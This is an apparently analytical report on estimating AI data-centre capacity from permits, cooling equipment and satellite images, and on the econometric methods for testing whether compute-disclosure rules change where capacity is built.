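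A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit application lists the number and size of those generators. Their combined capacity is often close to the site's peak power, though this is less reliable at the largest sites. Permits can also reveal the owner and the number of planned buildings.

**Estimating power from cooling.** Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power they can draw. The researchers count the units and fans and estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of products. Then:

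IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, giving it a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit gives almost exactly the same result. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and the building's total power, which for Google is usually assumed to be 1.2 times IT power. The building's IT power should therefore be between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

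The number of chips at a site is its IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. If a chip draws 1 kilowatt and the extra equipment raises that to 1.74 kilowatts, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power holds about 57,000 chips. If each chip performs 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, the site has about 144,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts usually guess the chip type from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. If the chips are actually an older type that uses the same power but runs at half the speed, the true figure is 72,000, even with an exact power estimate.

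In early March 2026, a crane stood over Building 4 at Horinger. By 12 May, the blur of moving fans and the cars parked outside indicated that the building was running, and Epoch AI raised its estimate for the site from 19,000 to 41,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody knows which day in those ten weeks the chips came into use. Charts that draw a line between observations, such as Globaia's *The Build-out*, rely on guesses about what happened in between. A study of a rule that took effect in April would need to treat the opening date as a range.

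### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI expects about 80% of the IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that means a true value between about 71 and 140 megawatts. Where researchers could compare the cooling model's estimate with another figure, such as one based on a known number of chips, the estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. They had tuned the model partly on those same comparisons, so it may be less accurate at new sites.

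Independent errors at many sites would largely cancel out in a national total, but an error affecting a whole type of building would not. The cooling model cannot yet handle Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers at first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Errors that stay the same over time matter less in a study of change, since a site overestimated by 30% at both dates still has the right growth rate. However, correcting the error between the two dates would make capacity falsely appear to fall.

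Missing sites are a larger problem. On 3 December 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the AI computing capacity operating worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI calculates this figure by comparing the database with its estimate of total chip sales, so errors in the sales data also affect it.

The database is not a random sample of sites either. Small sites are easy to miss, many local governments do not put permits online, and the researchers mostly leave out sites that opened before 2024. They also accept smaller sites abroad than in the United States to widen their coverage. When the database had 86 sites, only three were Chinese, which Globaia attributes to the limits of open sources. Each country's share of the database's total capacity is therefore not its share of world capacity.

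### Where the capacity is now

The available measures agree that the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. They agree much less about China.

*AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) counted more than 23 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds under construction in September 2025. *Compute Forecast*, by the forecasting project Europe 2031, recalculated China's share of ownership in units of power instead of H100-equivalents.

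| Measure | Date | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of AI data centres, by site | 2024 | 67% | – | Xie and colleagues |
| Performance of known GPU clusters, by site | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Data-centre power under construction | September 2025 | about 75% | – | Arnold |
| Computing power of chips, by owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
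| Electrical power of chips, by owner | 2026 forecast | – | about 11% | Europe 2031 |
| Planned power of AI data centres, by site | 2030 | 73% | 5% | Xie and colleagues |
| Cloud regions with GPUs | October 2023 | 22% | 27% | Lehdonvirta and colleagues |

China leads only in the number of cloud regions, and that lead disappears after accounting for chip quality. Eight American regions offered the H100, then Nvidia's best chip, and no Chinese region did.

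China's share of owned chips doubles when the unit changes from computing power to electricity, because its chips need more electricity for the same work. The Chinese site at Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site that Epoch AI covers, has about 1,180. Measuring capacity in megawatts would therefore overstate Chinese capacity, and it would also miss gains from chip upgrades. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that by 2028 Google will raise the Omaha site's IT power by two-thirds but its computing power by a factor of four and a half, mostly by installing better chips.

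The 5% figure probably understates what China can use, since it leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The 15% figure comes from an older and very incomplete list of clusters. For the present stock inside China, a range of 5% to 15% is about as precise as these sources allow.

Epoch AI's list includes 15 sites in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Neither California nor New York is among the top five states. If the list is representative, these two states have few very large sites that their disclosure laws could drive away, so any effect of those laws would come mainly from companies deciding not to build there.

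### When disclosure changes the count

A disclosure rule can make capacity easier to find without changing how much exists. The capacity that researchers measure is the true capacity multiplied by the share of it they have found:

measured capacity = true capacity × coverage.

Suppose a country has 10 million H100-equivalents and researchers know of 46% of them, or 4.6 million. A new rule then reveals more sites and raises coverage to 55%. Researchers now count 5.5 million, an increase of about 20%, although no chips were added. If the rule also drove away 16% of the country's capacity, the count would stay at about 4.6 million and the rule would appear to have had no effect.

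Comparing countries does not remove the error if only one of them has the rule. Two countries with equal capacity and 46% coverage would each have half of the measured total. After one adopted the rule and its disclosure improved, it would appear to have 54%. The error can also go the other way. If companies responded by keeping their sites out of the news and coverage fell from 46% to 40%, measured capacity would fall by 13%, and researchers could mistake this for capacity moving abroad.

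Coverage also changes without any new rule. The database covered about 15% of world capacity in November 2025, according to an article reposted on Poliverso, and 44% by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Coverage rose because the database's researchers found more sites. Anyone comparing the raw totals from November 2025 and December 2026 would see measured capacity triple even if true capacity had not changed.

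Current AI rules are unlikely to cause a large jump in database coverage, because none of them requires companies to publish where their clusters are. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that Norway already requires data-centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. A public version of such a register could add many sites to a database at once.

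The best way to avoid mistaking newly disclosed sites for new capacity is to count each site from the date it opened. If a register published in 2027 reveals a site that opened in 2025, researchers should add it to the totals for 2025 and 2026 as well, using old satellite images to work out when each building came into use. Recording how they found each site also helps, because they can then repeat the analysis without the sites that only the register revealed. By comparing two independent lists, they can estimate how many sites are missing from both.

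Backdating works less well for the newest sites. A register records them almost immediately, while sites in countries without one may go undetected for a year or more. Recent growth would therefore look faster where disclosure is compulsory. To avoid this, a researcher can wait until the slower sources cover the same period, or use only sources that are equally available for both groups of countries, such as satellite images.

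## Comparing capacity before and after a rule

A researcher with dated counts of training capacity can test a disclosure rule most simply by comparing capacity before and after it. Two totals are not enough, because capacity was already growing and would have grown without the rule. An interrupted time series accounts for this by fitting a trend to the period before the rule, extending it past the rule's date as the counterfactual, and measuring the gap between that line and actual capacity.

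The method is common in public health. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, demonstrate it on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of hospital admissions for acute heart problems, they found that admissions fell by 11% after the ban (95% interval about 8% to 14%). The case suited the method unusually well because admissions changed little from month to month and the immediate effects of smoke on the heart wear off quickly, so any benefit would appear soon after the ban. The method suits AI capacity less well because capacity multiplies within a year and a new site can take two years to build.

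### The regression

Capacity grows by a percentage each quarter, not by a fixed amount, so its logarithm follows something closer to a straight line. The standard model is then:

ln Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Xₜ + β₃(t − T₀)Xₜ + εₜ

- Yₜ is the capacity in quarter t.
- β₀ is the level at which the line starts.
- β₁ is the growth per quarter before the rule.
- T₀ is the quarter in which the rule begins.
- Xₜ is 0 before the rule and 1 from T₀ onwards.
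- β₂ is the sudden change in level at T₀.
- β₃ is the change in the growth rate after T₀.
- εₜ is the part of the outcome that the model leaves unexplained.

After k quarters, the gap between actual capacity and the old trend is β₂ + β₃k in logarithms, or 100 × (e^(β₂ + β₃k) − 1) per cent. Suppose β₁ is 0.30, which means capacity grows 3.3-fold a year on the old trend. If β₂ is −0.05 and β₃ is −0.02, capacity drops about 5% below that trend at once and falls roughly another 2% behind each quarter. After a year it is 12% below.

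The tutorial's original formula omitted T₀ from the last term, which changes the meaning of β₂. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) corrected the mistake in a corrigendum. If the rule begins in the eighth quarter of the data, the uncorrected formula would give β₂ as +0.11 in this example, and a researcher could mistake an immediate 5% fall for a 12% rise.

A researcher has to decide in advance whether to expect a change in level, slope or both, and after what delay. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that choosing the shape by looking at the outcome increases the risk of mistaking random variation for an effect. A disclosure rule is unlikely to cause a sudden drop in the number of running chips, since owners rarely abandon finished sites. Slower growth after a delay is more plausible. Construction starts could fall suddenly, because a company can cancel a project as soon as it reads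 the rule.

Errors in neighbouring quarters tend to resemble each other (autocorrelation). Autocorrelation is severe in totals of installed capacity, because most of the chips in one quarter's total are also in the next. A model that ignores it will usually give uncertainty intervals that are too narrow. Analysing the capacity added each quarter, instead of the running total, reduces the problem.

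### How fast growth creates false effects

Epoch AI estimated from chip sales that world computing capacity had doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate, capacity grows 3.28-fold in a year, compared with 2.83-fold if it doubles every eight months. If a researcher assumes seven months when the true doubling time is eight, actual capacity will be 14% below the projection after one year and 26% below it after two, even if the rule did nothing. Assuming growth that is too slow can hide a real effect. If capacity would have doubled every six months without the rule, it would have grown fourfold in a year, and the rule could have removed 18% of it while actual capacity still matched the seven-month projection.

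The estimated doubling time could easily be off by a month. Epoch AI's 90% interval is six to eight months, and the estimate also depends on the year the data start. For Nvidia's chips alone, Epoch AI found growth of 2.3-fold a year since 2019, which is a doubling about every ten months.

The comparison for the American rule depends heavily on the trend's starting quarter. The table shows trends fitted to Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's worldwide quarterly sales, measured in H100-equivalents. Each trend uses data through the third quarter of 2023, the last full quarter before President Biden's order, and extends to the fourth quarter of 2024. Actual sales in that final quarter were about 1.24 million H100-equivalents.

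| First quarter in the trend | Fitted growth per year | Predicted sales, Q4 2024 | Apparent shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 3.6-fold | 1.29 million | 4% |
| Q3 2022 | 5.1-fold | 2.27 million | 45% |
| Q4 2022 | 8.4-fold | 4.76 million | 74% |

Moving the start of the trend by six months changes the estimated effect from almost nothing to a loss of three-quarters of sales. None of the three trends is a sound counterfactual, since each has only four to six data points and Nvidia's sales jumped in 2023 as the H100 reached customers. Adding earlier data would help only if sales were following the same trend then. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise plotting the earlier data first, because including them can make the projection worse if the trend has changed.

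In an October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, a surge that Epoch AI links to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to the new H100. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore find that growth more than halved just as the American government began collecting reports. The end of a worldwide buying rush is a far better explanation for the slowdown than a survey of at most 15 companies. Worldwide sales figures also could not show whether capacity had moved between countries.

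### Which date to use

Companies can react to a rule when it is proposed and may still not pass, when adoption makes it nearly certain, when the first duty requires paperwork, or when enforcement begins and they face penalties. Any of these could serve as the rule's starting date in a comparison. For location, the best main date is usually the first on which a company planning a site could reasonably expect the rule to apply. For example, a company choosing a site in spring 2026 already knew that New York's duties would begin in January 2027, and the site would operate mostly after that date. For late or missing reports, the date of the first duty or of enforcement is more suitable.

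Reactions before the chosen date, known as anticipation, distort the trend. Suppose companies start 10 sites a quarter, and a rule reduces this to 8. If they learn of the rule two quarters early, starts in the four quarters before the date might be 10, 10, 8 and 8. A straight line fitted to these points predicts 7 starts in the next quarter. The 8 actual starts then look like a 14% increase over the trend, although the rule cut construction by a fifth.

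Anticipation can also exaggerate an effect. If companies hurry to start before the rule, the same four quarters might be 10, 10, 12 and 12. The line then predicts 13 starts, so 8 starts look like a fall of 38%.

To keep early reactions to the rule out of the trend, researchers can fit it only to data from before companies could have known about the rule, and leave out the quarters between that point and the rule's start. They then have to project the trend further from less data. Researchers should choose one main cutoff date before looking at the results, then report whether other dates give a different answer.

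### How construction time delays a response

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long different ways of adding computing capacity take. The last column of the table uses those estimates to show when the capacity would be ready if a company had decided to add it on 30 October 2023, the date of the American order.

| How a company adds capacity | Usual lead time | When the change would appear |
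|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Almost none | November 2023 |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months | Spring 2024 |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years | October 2024 to October 2025 |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years | October 2025 to October 2026 |

Other estimates are similar. The CNN report *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built* (Goldman, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for a typical American data centre. The large sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, including projected dates. One exception is xAI's first Colossus cluster, with more than 100,000 H100 chips, which was built in 122 days.

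The opening dates are partly assumptions. When Epoch AI lacks direct evidence that a site is running, it assumes that operation begins 150 days after workers finish the roof, provided that cooling and power equipment are in place. Even a 75-day error could put a site in the wrong quarter, which matters because the rule lasted only five quarters.

Delays have also become more common. According to Goldman Sachs, about 72% of planned data-centre capacity used to open on time, but only about half of the AI capacity scheduled up to 2028 is likely to. Shortages of transformers and other equipment are among the causes. Companies' published opening dates are therefore a poor guide to what would have happened without a disclosure rule, since a site that opens late would probably have been late anyway.

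### The American rule of 2023–2025

The American federal rule is the best case for a before-and-after study because it covered clusters as well as training runs and has a beginning and an end. On 26 January 2024, the day the Commerce Department's survey went out, Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) still described it as in preparation. Three days later, the White House said that agencies had already used their powers to make developers report, according to Orrick's *White House provides three-month update on its AI executive order* (2024). This uncertainty about the start date doesn't matter in quarterly data, since all these days fall in the first quarter of 2024.

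President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, after it had been in force for just under 15 months and the survey for just under 12. A study of location should use 30 October 2023 as its main date, because from then on a company planning a large cluster knew it would have to report the cluster's location.

Hardly any large site could have gone from decision to opening in that time. With a construction time of 18 to 24 months, sites that companies chose while the order was in force would open between about April 2025 and January 2027. Any shortfall would therefore appear mostly after the order ended, and the period to examine is not quite over. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend checking whether an effect reverses when a government withdraws the rule, but this delay complicates the check. Construction starts could recover within months, while completed capacity might keep falling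 behind for up to two years.

The available data on completed capacity show no decline in the American share. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled the list of GPU clusters that Epoch AI now maintains and added up their performance by country. The American share was about 70% at the start of 2019 and about 75% in March 2025, two months after the revocation. China's share rose from about 20% to 40% by early 2022 and then fell to 15%, but the researchers were unsure whether the rise was real.

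These shares don't support more detailed conclusions, because the list leaves out most of the world's capacity, and Pilz and colleagues warn that a single additional system can change the distribution. For example, Colossus had grown to 200,000 chips by March 2025, and removing it from that month's totals would lower the American share from 75% to about 70%, erasing the whole gain since 2019. The United States also restricted chip exports during these years, which affected the shares of China and other countries for reasons unrelated to disclosure.

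The first phase of Colossus was running by September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so xAI built it entirely while the order was in force. It had about 100,000 H100 chips, roughly twice the size at which the order required a cluster's owner to report. The reporting requirement did not stop xAI from building in Tennessee, but xAI is only one company and was in a hurry, so its choice is weak evidence about other companies.

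### Signs that appear sooner

When an outcome responds slowly, Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest measuring an earlier step towards it. For example, a study of a smoking ban might count smokers instead of lung cancer cases. For training capacity, the earlier steps include permits, announcements, cloud contracts and the start of construction.

Permits come before most of the building work and usually take months to obtain, according to ITPro's *The biggest hurdles for data center contruction*. A consultant told ITPro that some American states let a company prepare the ground without an air permit, but not turn on any equipment that produces emissions. Permit applications overstate construction, however, because developers typically apply in several regions for one project and then pick the most promising site, according to Goldman Sachs. Goldman reports plans for 3,969 new American data centres,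 of which only 802 are under construction. A company worried about a disclosure rule might file an extra application abroad as a precaution and never build there, so applications abroad would rise without any capacity moving.

Construction starts are harder to duplicate, and satellite images show them. Epoch AI's site histories include six American projects that had no working chips in entries dated between September and December 2024. Three were Google's, in Fort Wayne, Kansas City and Midlothian, and the others were Meta's Hyperion, CoreWeave's site in Denton and Fluidstack's Lake Mariner. At least three of the six had working chips by April 2026. Companies were evidently still pursuing large American sites in the order's last months.

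This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the database launched in November 2025. A project cancelled in early 2024 would probably never have entered it, so the surviving sites don't show how many others the order discouraged. The published series of record-breaking sites begins in August 2024, ten months after the order, so there is no earlier trend for comparison. From then until May 2026, every record-holding site was American, and the record rose from 80,000 to 760,000 H100-equivalents. Without data from 2022 and 2023, nobody can say whether it would have risen faster if there had been no order.

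**Announcements** are available quickly but are easy to misread. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, on 21 January 2025, one day after the revocation. A study that counted announced dollars would show an enormous jump just after the revocation, even though builders had started work in 2024 on the site in Abilene, Texas, that became Stargate's first, according to the dates in Epoch AI's study of lead times. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* also mentions earlier reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a facility called Stargate for 2028. The project was under way while the reporting duty applied, so the revocation cannot explain why it began.

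**Cloud contracts** could in theory change within days. Google lets customers reserve chips between six hours and three days ahead, but Epoch AI estimates that such rentals support training runs of around 10^24 FLOP, or 1% of the American threshold. The customers who could move most easily therefore did not have to report. Developers covered by the rule negotiate long private contracts, and the public details often omit the site. No known public series tracks these contracts by location from before October 2023, so they offer no usable evidence about the American rule.

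### What finding no effect means

When a study finds no change, the rule may have had no effect, or the study may have had too little data to detect one. To help distinguish these cases, researchers report the smallest effect they could have detected. This is usually defined as the smallest effect that the study would have had an 80% chance of finding statistically significant at the 5% level. It is about 2.8 times the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate.

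Epoch AI's growth estimate has a 90% interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold a year, which implies a standard error of about 0.127 in the logarithm of annual growth. Over the order's 15 months, the standard error becomes 0.159. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.44, which corresponds to a fall of 36%. A study would probably have missed a smaller fall. This threshold is optimistic because it ignores ordinary variation between quarters and uses a worldwide series that continues well past the rule. A trend based only on American sites before October 2023 would be much less certain.

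The order probably had a far smaller effect on completed capacity. If it had immediately cut companies' new commitments to American capacity by 20%, a strong reaction to a survey, American capacity would have been only 3% below its old trend when the order ended. This assumes that a quarter of new capacity takes six months to arrive, that the rest takes 18 months, and that capacity would otherwise grow 3.3-fold a year. Finding no change in completed capacity by January 2025 is therefore almost no evidence against even a strong effect on companies' plans.

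Construction starts would show the full 20% fall at once, but there may be too few of them to detect it. If starts occur independently and at a steady rate, detecting a 20% fall takes about 350 starts before the rule and 280 after it. Epoch AI's database has 99 sites in total. Counting all American data centres would give larger numbers, but most of them have no large AI clusters and their owners have no reason to respond to the rule, so including them would dilute any effect.

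Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend simulating a study before running it when there are few time points or the expected effect is small. A researcher can create thousands of artificial histories with a known fall in capacity, apply the planned regression to each, and count how often it detects the fall. If it rarely detects a fall of plausible size, the researcher should choose another outcome or wait for more data.

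A useful report of a null result gives the estimate, its interval and the smallest detectable effect for each outcome. An interval from a 3% fall to a 2% rise and one from a 40% fall to a 50% rise could both be described as "no significant effect", but only the first would be good evidence that a rule hardly mattered. For the American order, the known data show no fall in completed capacity, but a fall of less than about 36% would probably have gone undetected, and the order lasted only 15 months, so it had little time to cause one.

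## Comparing places with and without a rule

A before-and-after comparison can mistake a worldwide event, such as the end of the 2023 buying rush, for an effect of a disclosure rule. Places without the rule help to correct this, because the same event reached them too. Difference-in-differences takes the change in capacity in the places with the rule, which researchers call treated, and subtracts the change over the same period in the places without it:

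effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before).

Measuring growth in percentage terms instead of absolute terms can reverse a rule's estimated effect. Suppose country A adopts a rule and grows from 4 to 9 million H100-equivalents, while country B has no rule and grows from 2 to 5 million. A gained 5 million and B gained 3 million, so in absolute terms the rule seems to have added 2 million. But A grew 2.25-fold and B grew 2.5-fold. At B's rate, A would have reached 10 million, so in percentage terms the rule seems to have reduced A's capacity by 10%. Percentages usually suit AI capacity better, so researchers use logarithms, or a count model when many places have no sites.

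### Parallel trends

The method assumes that without the rule both groups would have changed by the same amount, or by the same percentage if the researcher uses logarithms. This parallel-trends assumption allows the groups to start at very different levels.

Researchers can't observe what places with the rule would have done without it, so they check how those places compared with places without the rule in the years before it. In an event study, they estimate the gap in training capacity between the two groups separately for each period before and after the rule. If the gap is steady before the rule and changes afterward, the rule is a more plausible cause of the change.

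The comparison can mislead even if the gap in capacity between the places was steady before the rule. A government might adopt a disclosure rule because it expects several huge clusters to open soon. Capacity would then jump just after the rule began, and the study would overestimate how much capacity the rule attracted.

### Rules that start on different dates

California's law took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. Researchers have traditionally analysed such staggered adoption using two-way fixed effects, a regression with a constant for each place and for each date. This method can give wrong estimates because it sometimes compares places that adopt the rule later with places that already have it.

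In this invented example, each state would start 10 sites a year without a rule. A rule reduces that number by one in the first year after it takes effect and by three in the second.

| State | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (rule from 2026) | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| New York (rule from 2027) | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Texas (no rule) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Comparing New York with Texas correctly shows that New York's rule reduced its starts by one from 2026 to 2027. Comparing New York with California makes the rule look as if it added a site, because California's starts fall by two over the same period while New York's fall by one.

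Newer estimators, such as those by Sun and Abraham and by Callaway and Sant'Anna, avoid the bad comparison. They group places by the date they adopted the rule and compare each group only with places that have not adopted it yet or never do. They then average the results by time since adoption. In the example, the effect is −1 in the first year, based on both states, and −3 in the second year, based on California alone. However, suitable comparison places run out as more governments adopt rules.

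### A synthetic comparison for one place

When only one place has a rule, there may be no single place similar enough to compare it with. Synthetic control compares it with a weighted average of several places instead. As Abadie (2021) explains in *Using Synthetic Controls*, the researcher starts with a "donor pool" of places that the rule did not affect and gives each a weight. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. A computer chooses them so that, before the rule, the weighted average matches the place with the rule as closely as possible in the outcome and in other characteristics that predict it. The estimated effect is the later outcome in the place with the rule minus the weighted average of the outcomes in the other places at that time.

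Suppose capacity grew 60% a year in country A before its rule, 40% in B and 80% in C. An equally weighted average of B and C matches A's growth, so it can serve as a synthetic version of A. If B grows 30% and C 50% in the year after the rule, the synthetic A grows 40%. If the real A grows only 34%, it ends the year about 4% below the synthetic one. An actual study would match many quarters, and perhaps electricity prices and construction costs as well.

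Abadie notes that weights adding up to one make sense only if the researcher adjusts for differences in size between places. The United States has roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power, so no weighted average of other countries could match its capacity. A study would have to match growth rates instead.

### When capacity moves to the comparison place

All these methods assume that a rule in one place has no effect on capacity in the places used for comparison. Displacement violates that assumption. Suppose regions A and B each have 100 units, and A adopts a rule that moves 10 of its units to B. A falls to 90 and B rises to 110, so the comparison gives

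(90 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −20.

A lost only 10 units, and the world lost none. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) shows that when a treatment also affects the comparison places, the estimate is the effect on the treated places minus the effect on the comparison places. We cannot tell the size or direction of either effect from the estimate alone. The estimate would also be −20 if the rule had cancelled 20 units in A and had no effect on B.

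The error could be especially large for the United States. If the country has 75% of world capacity and a rule moves a tenth of that abroad, the rest of the world's share rises from 25% to 32.5%, an increase of 30%. The true American loss is 10%, but a comparison that assumes American capacity would otherwise have grown by the same 30% would put the loss at 31%.

Using more comparison places can reduce the error. If A's 10 units went to any of 19 comparison places, those places would gain an average of about half a unit, and the estimate would be −10.5. But synthetic control may put most of its weight on the few places that most resemble A, and companies leaving A might well choose those same places.

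To find out whether capacity moved, a researcher can divide the places without the rule into likely and unlikely destinations before looking at the results. A likely destination might have spare electricity and sites run by companies that also operate where the rule applies. In the next table, every region's capacity starts at 100 and would have grown by 30 if no region had a rule. Region A has the rule, B is a likely destination and C is an unlikely one.

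| What the rule does | A | B | C | A minus B | A minus C | B minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 10 units from A to B | 120 | 140 | 130 | −20 | −10 | +10 |
| Cancels 10 units in A | 120 | 130 | 130 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Cancels 20 units in A | 110 | 130 | 130 | −20 | −20 | 0 |

Comparing B with C can distinguish the first row from the last, which comparing A with B cannot do. But a good C is hard to find, because a place that cannot attract data centres from A probably differs from A in other ways too, which makes parallel trends less likely.

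A place can also gain from its neighbours' rules and then adopt one of its own. *Accounting for spillover when using the augmented synthetic control method* (2025) separates these two effects in its study of local Covid lockdowns in Chile. Suppose New York would have 100 units of training capacity if no state had a rule, 106 if only its neighbours had one, and 98 if they all did. The spillover from the neighbours' rules is +6, the direct effect of New York's own rule is −8, and the total effect is −2. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) extends this separation to places that adopt a policy on different dates. This requires the further assumption that the spillover on places that never adopt the policy can be used to estimate the spillover on those that do.

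### Data-transfer laws and data-centre openings

The closest study of regulation and data-centre location concerns privacy law. In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) asked whether countries that restrict sending personal data abroad get more data centres. They published a first version in January 2026 and revised it in April with a different sample and a new classification of the laws.

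The paper counts new data centres in each country and year from 2010 to 2024, using a commercial property database from S&P Global. The database relies on company filings and similar disclosures, so it covers large listed firms better than small or state-owned ones. The January version has 195 countries, 63 of them treated, and the April version has 158, 71 of them treated. In the April data, 68% of country-years have no openings and one has 189.

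A language model read each country's law and rated it from 0 (no restrictions) to 6 (a regulator must approve every transfer). A country counts as treated from the first year its law reaches level 4, the level of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A human reviewer independently rated 20 of the laws and agreed with the model on all of them, but rewording the model's instructions changed whether a law reached level 4 in up to 14% of cases. The United States went from level 3 in the January version to level 0 in April, though it counts as untreated in both.

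The estimates below use Sun and Abraham's method and show the change in openings per year after a law, with standard errors in brackets. "Consumer-facing" countries are those whose industries are closer to the final buyer, so they probably handle more personal data.

| Countries | January version | April version |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.834 (1.247) | 0.680 (0.965) |
| Higher GDP | 1.195 (0.339) | 1.045 (0.578) |
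| Lower GDP | −0.164 (0.170) | 0.005 (0.044) |
| More consumer-facing | 0.608 (0.239) | 1.325 (0.664) |
| Less consumer-facing | 0.583 (2.060) | 0.075 (0.292) |

For all countries together, the 95% interval in the January version runs from a loss of 1.6 openings a year to a gain of 3.3, so the average effect could be negative or positive. The January estimate for higher-GDP countries, 40% above their average before the laws, looked much more certain. In the April version, the standard error for that estimate was larger and the interval just included zero.

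The April version also corrects for having tested six subgroups, since one of six may appear to show an effect by chance. After the correction, the p-value is 0.18 for consumer-facing countries and 0.32 for higher-GDP countries. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the laws had no effect, and neither value would normally count as evidence of one. When the researchers capped the values for each country's most extreme years, both results became clearly significant again. The evidence for more openings in some countries is suggestive, but depends on how the researchers treat a few exceptional years.

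These standard errors suggest that a study of disclosure rules may be able to detect only large effects. Even with 71 treated countries and 15 years of data, the April analysis of all countries could reliably detect only a change of at least about 2.7 openings a year, by the usual rule of 2.8 standard errors. That is 85% of the treated countries' earlier average.

Site counts also give a small server building the same weight as a gigawatt campus. When Kässi and Lehdonvirta measured electrical capacity instead, they found an extra 79 megawatts a year in consumer-facing countries, compared with an earlier average of 17. This increase is hard to reconcile with a one-third rise in openings. The capacity data record each site's latest size rather than its size at opening, which may explain part of the difference.

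To test for spillover, the researchers checked whether total data centre openings in the other countries of a region changed when one country adopted a law. The total stayed flat, so they found no sign that the laws drew data centres away from neighbours. The test cannot detect moves between regions, such as from Europe to North America. According to the April version, it would catch investment moving from Germany to Ireland or Finland, but the regional scheme puts Germany in Western Europe and the other two in Northern Europe. All three countries also have the GDPR, so none of them is an unaffected neighbour.

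Kässi and Lehdonvirta argue that long-distance moves are unlikely because many cloud services have to be close to their users to respond quickly. This argument does not apply to training, because no user is waiting for an answer. A study of training capacity would therefore need to look for gains on other continents.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta repeated their analysis on cryptocurrency mines as a placebo test and found no effect. These mines are data centres that process no personal data, so a data-transfer law gives them no reason to move, but they do respond to cheap power and may benefit from general subsidies for data centres. The absence of an effect therefore makes it less likely that broader pro-investment policies explain the main result. The mines come from the same S&P database, so the test also addresses the worry that privacy laws merely made data centres easier to find. A study of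 a disclosure rule could use clusters well below the rule's threshold in the same way, or subtract the change in those clusters from the main result, a method called triple differences.

*Regulating the cloud*, a master's thesis at Aalto University that Kässi advised and Lehdonvirta supervised, used a similar design but counted announcements of new sites by the largest cloud companies. It found no evidence that stricter transfer laws led to more announcements, even in the largest economies. It suggests that these companies comply through legal and organisational changes instead of moving equipment. The largest cloud companies own much of the world's AI capacity, so this result may be a better guide to training sites than one based on a count of all data centres.

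### Why data-transfer laws differ from disclosure rules

Kässi and Lehdonvirta explain their results with a "compliance quota". A firm can compute locally at price p_L or abroad at price p_R, and the law makes it do at least a share ω of its computing at home. If local computing is cheaper, the firm already does everything at home and the law changes nothing. If computing abroad is cheaper, the firm does only the required share at home and pays an average price of

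p = p_R + ω(p_L − p_R).

A stricter law raises ω and therefore the average price, so the firm uses less computing in total. In the model, total use is proportional to p^(−1/(1 − α)), where α is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how strongly output depends on computing. Local computing is ω times the total. It can rise even as the total falls, and it does so when

p_R(1 − α + αω) > αωp_L.

Suppose computing costs 1 abroad and 1.2 at home, α is 0.5, and a law raises the required local share from 20% to 40%. The average price rises from 1.04 to 1.08 and the firm's total computing falls by 7%, but its local computing rises by 85%. At the 40% share, raising the requirement further would reduce local computing only if computing at home cost more than 3.5 times as much as computing abroad.

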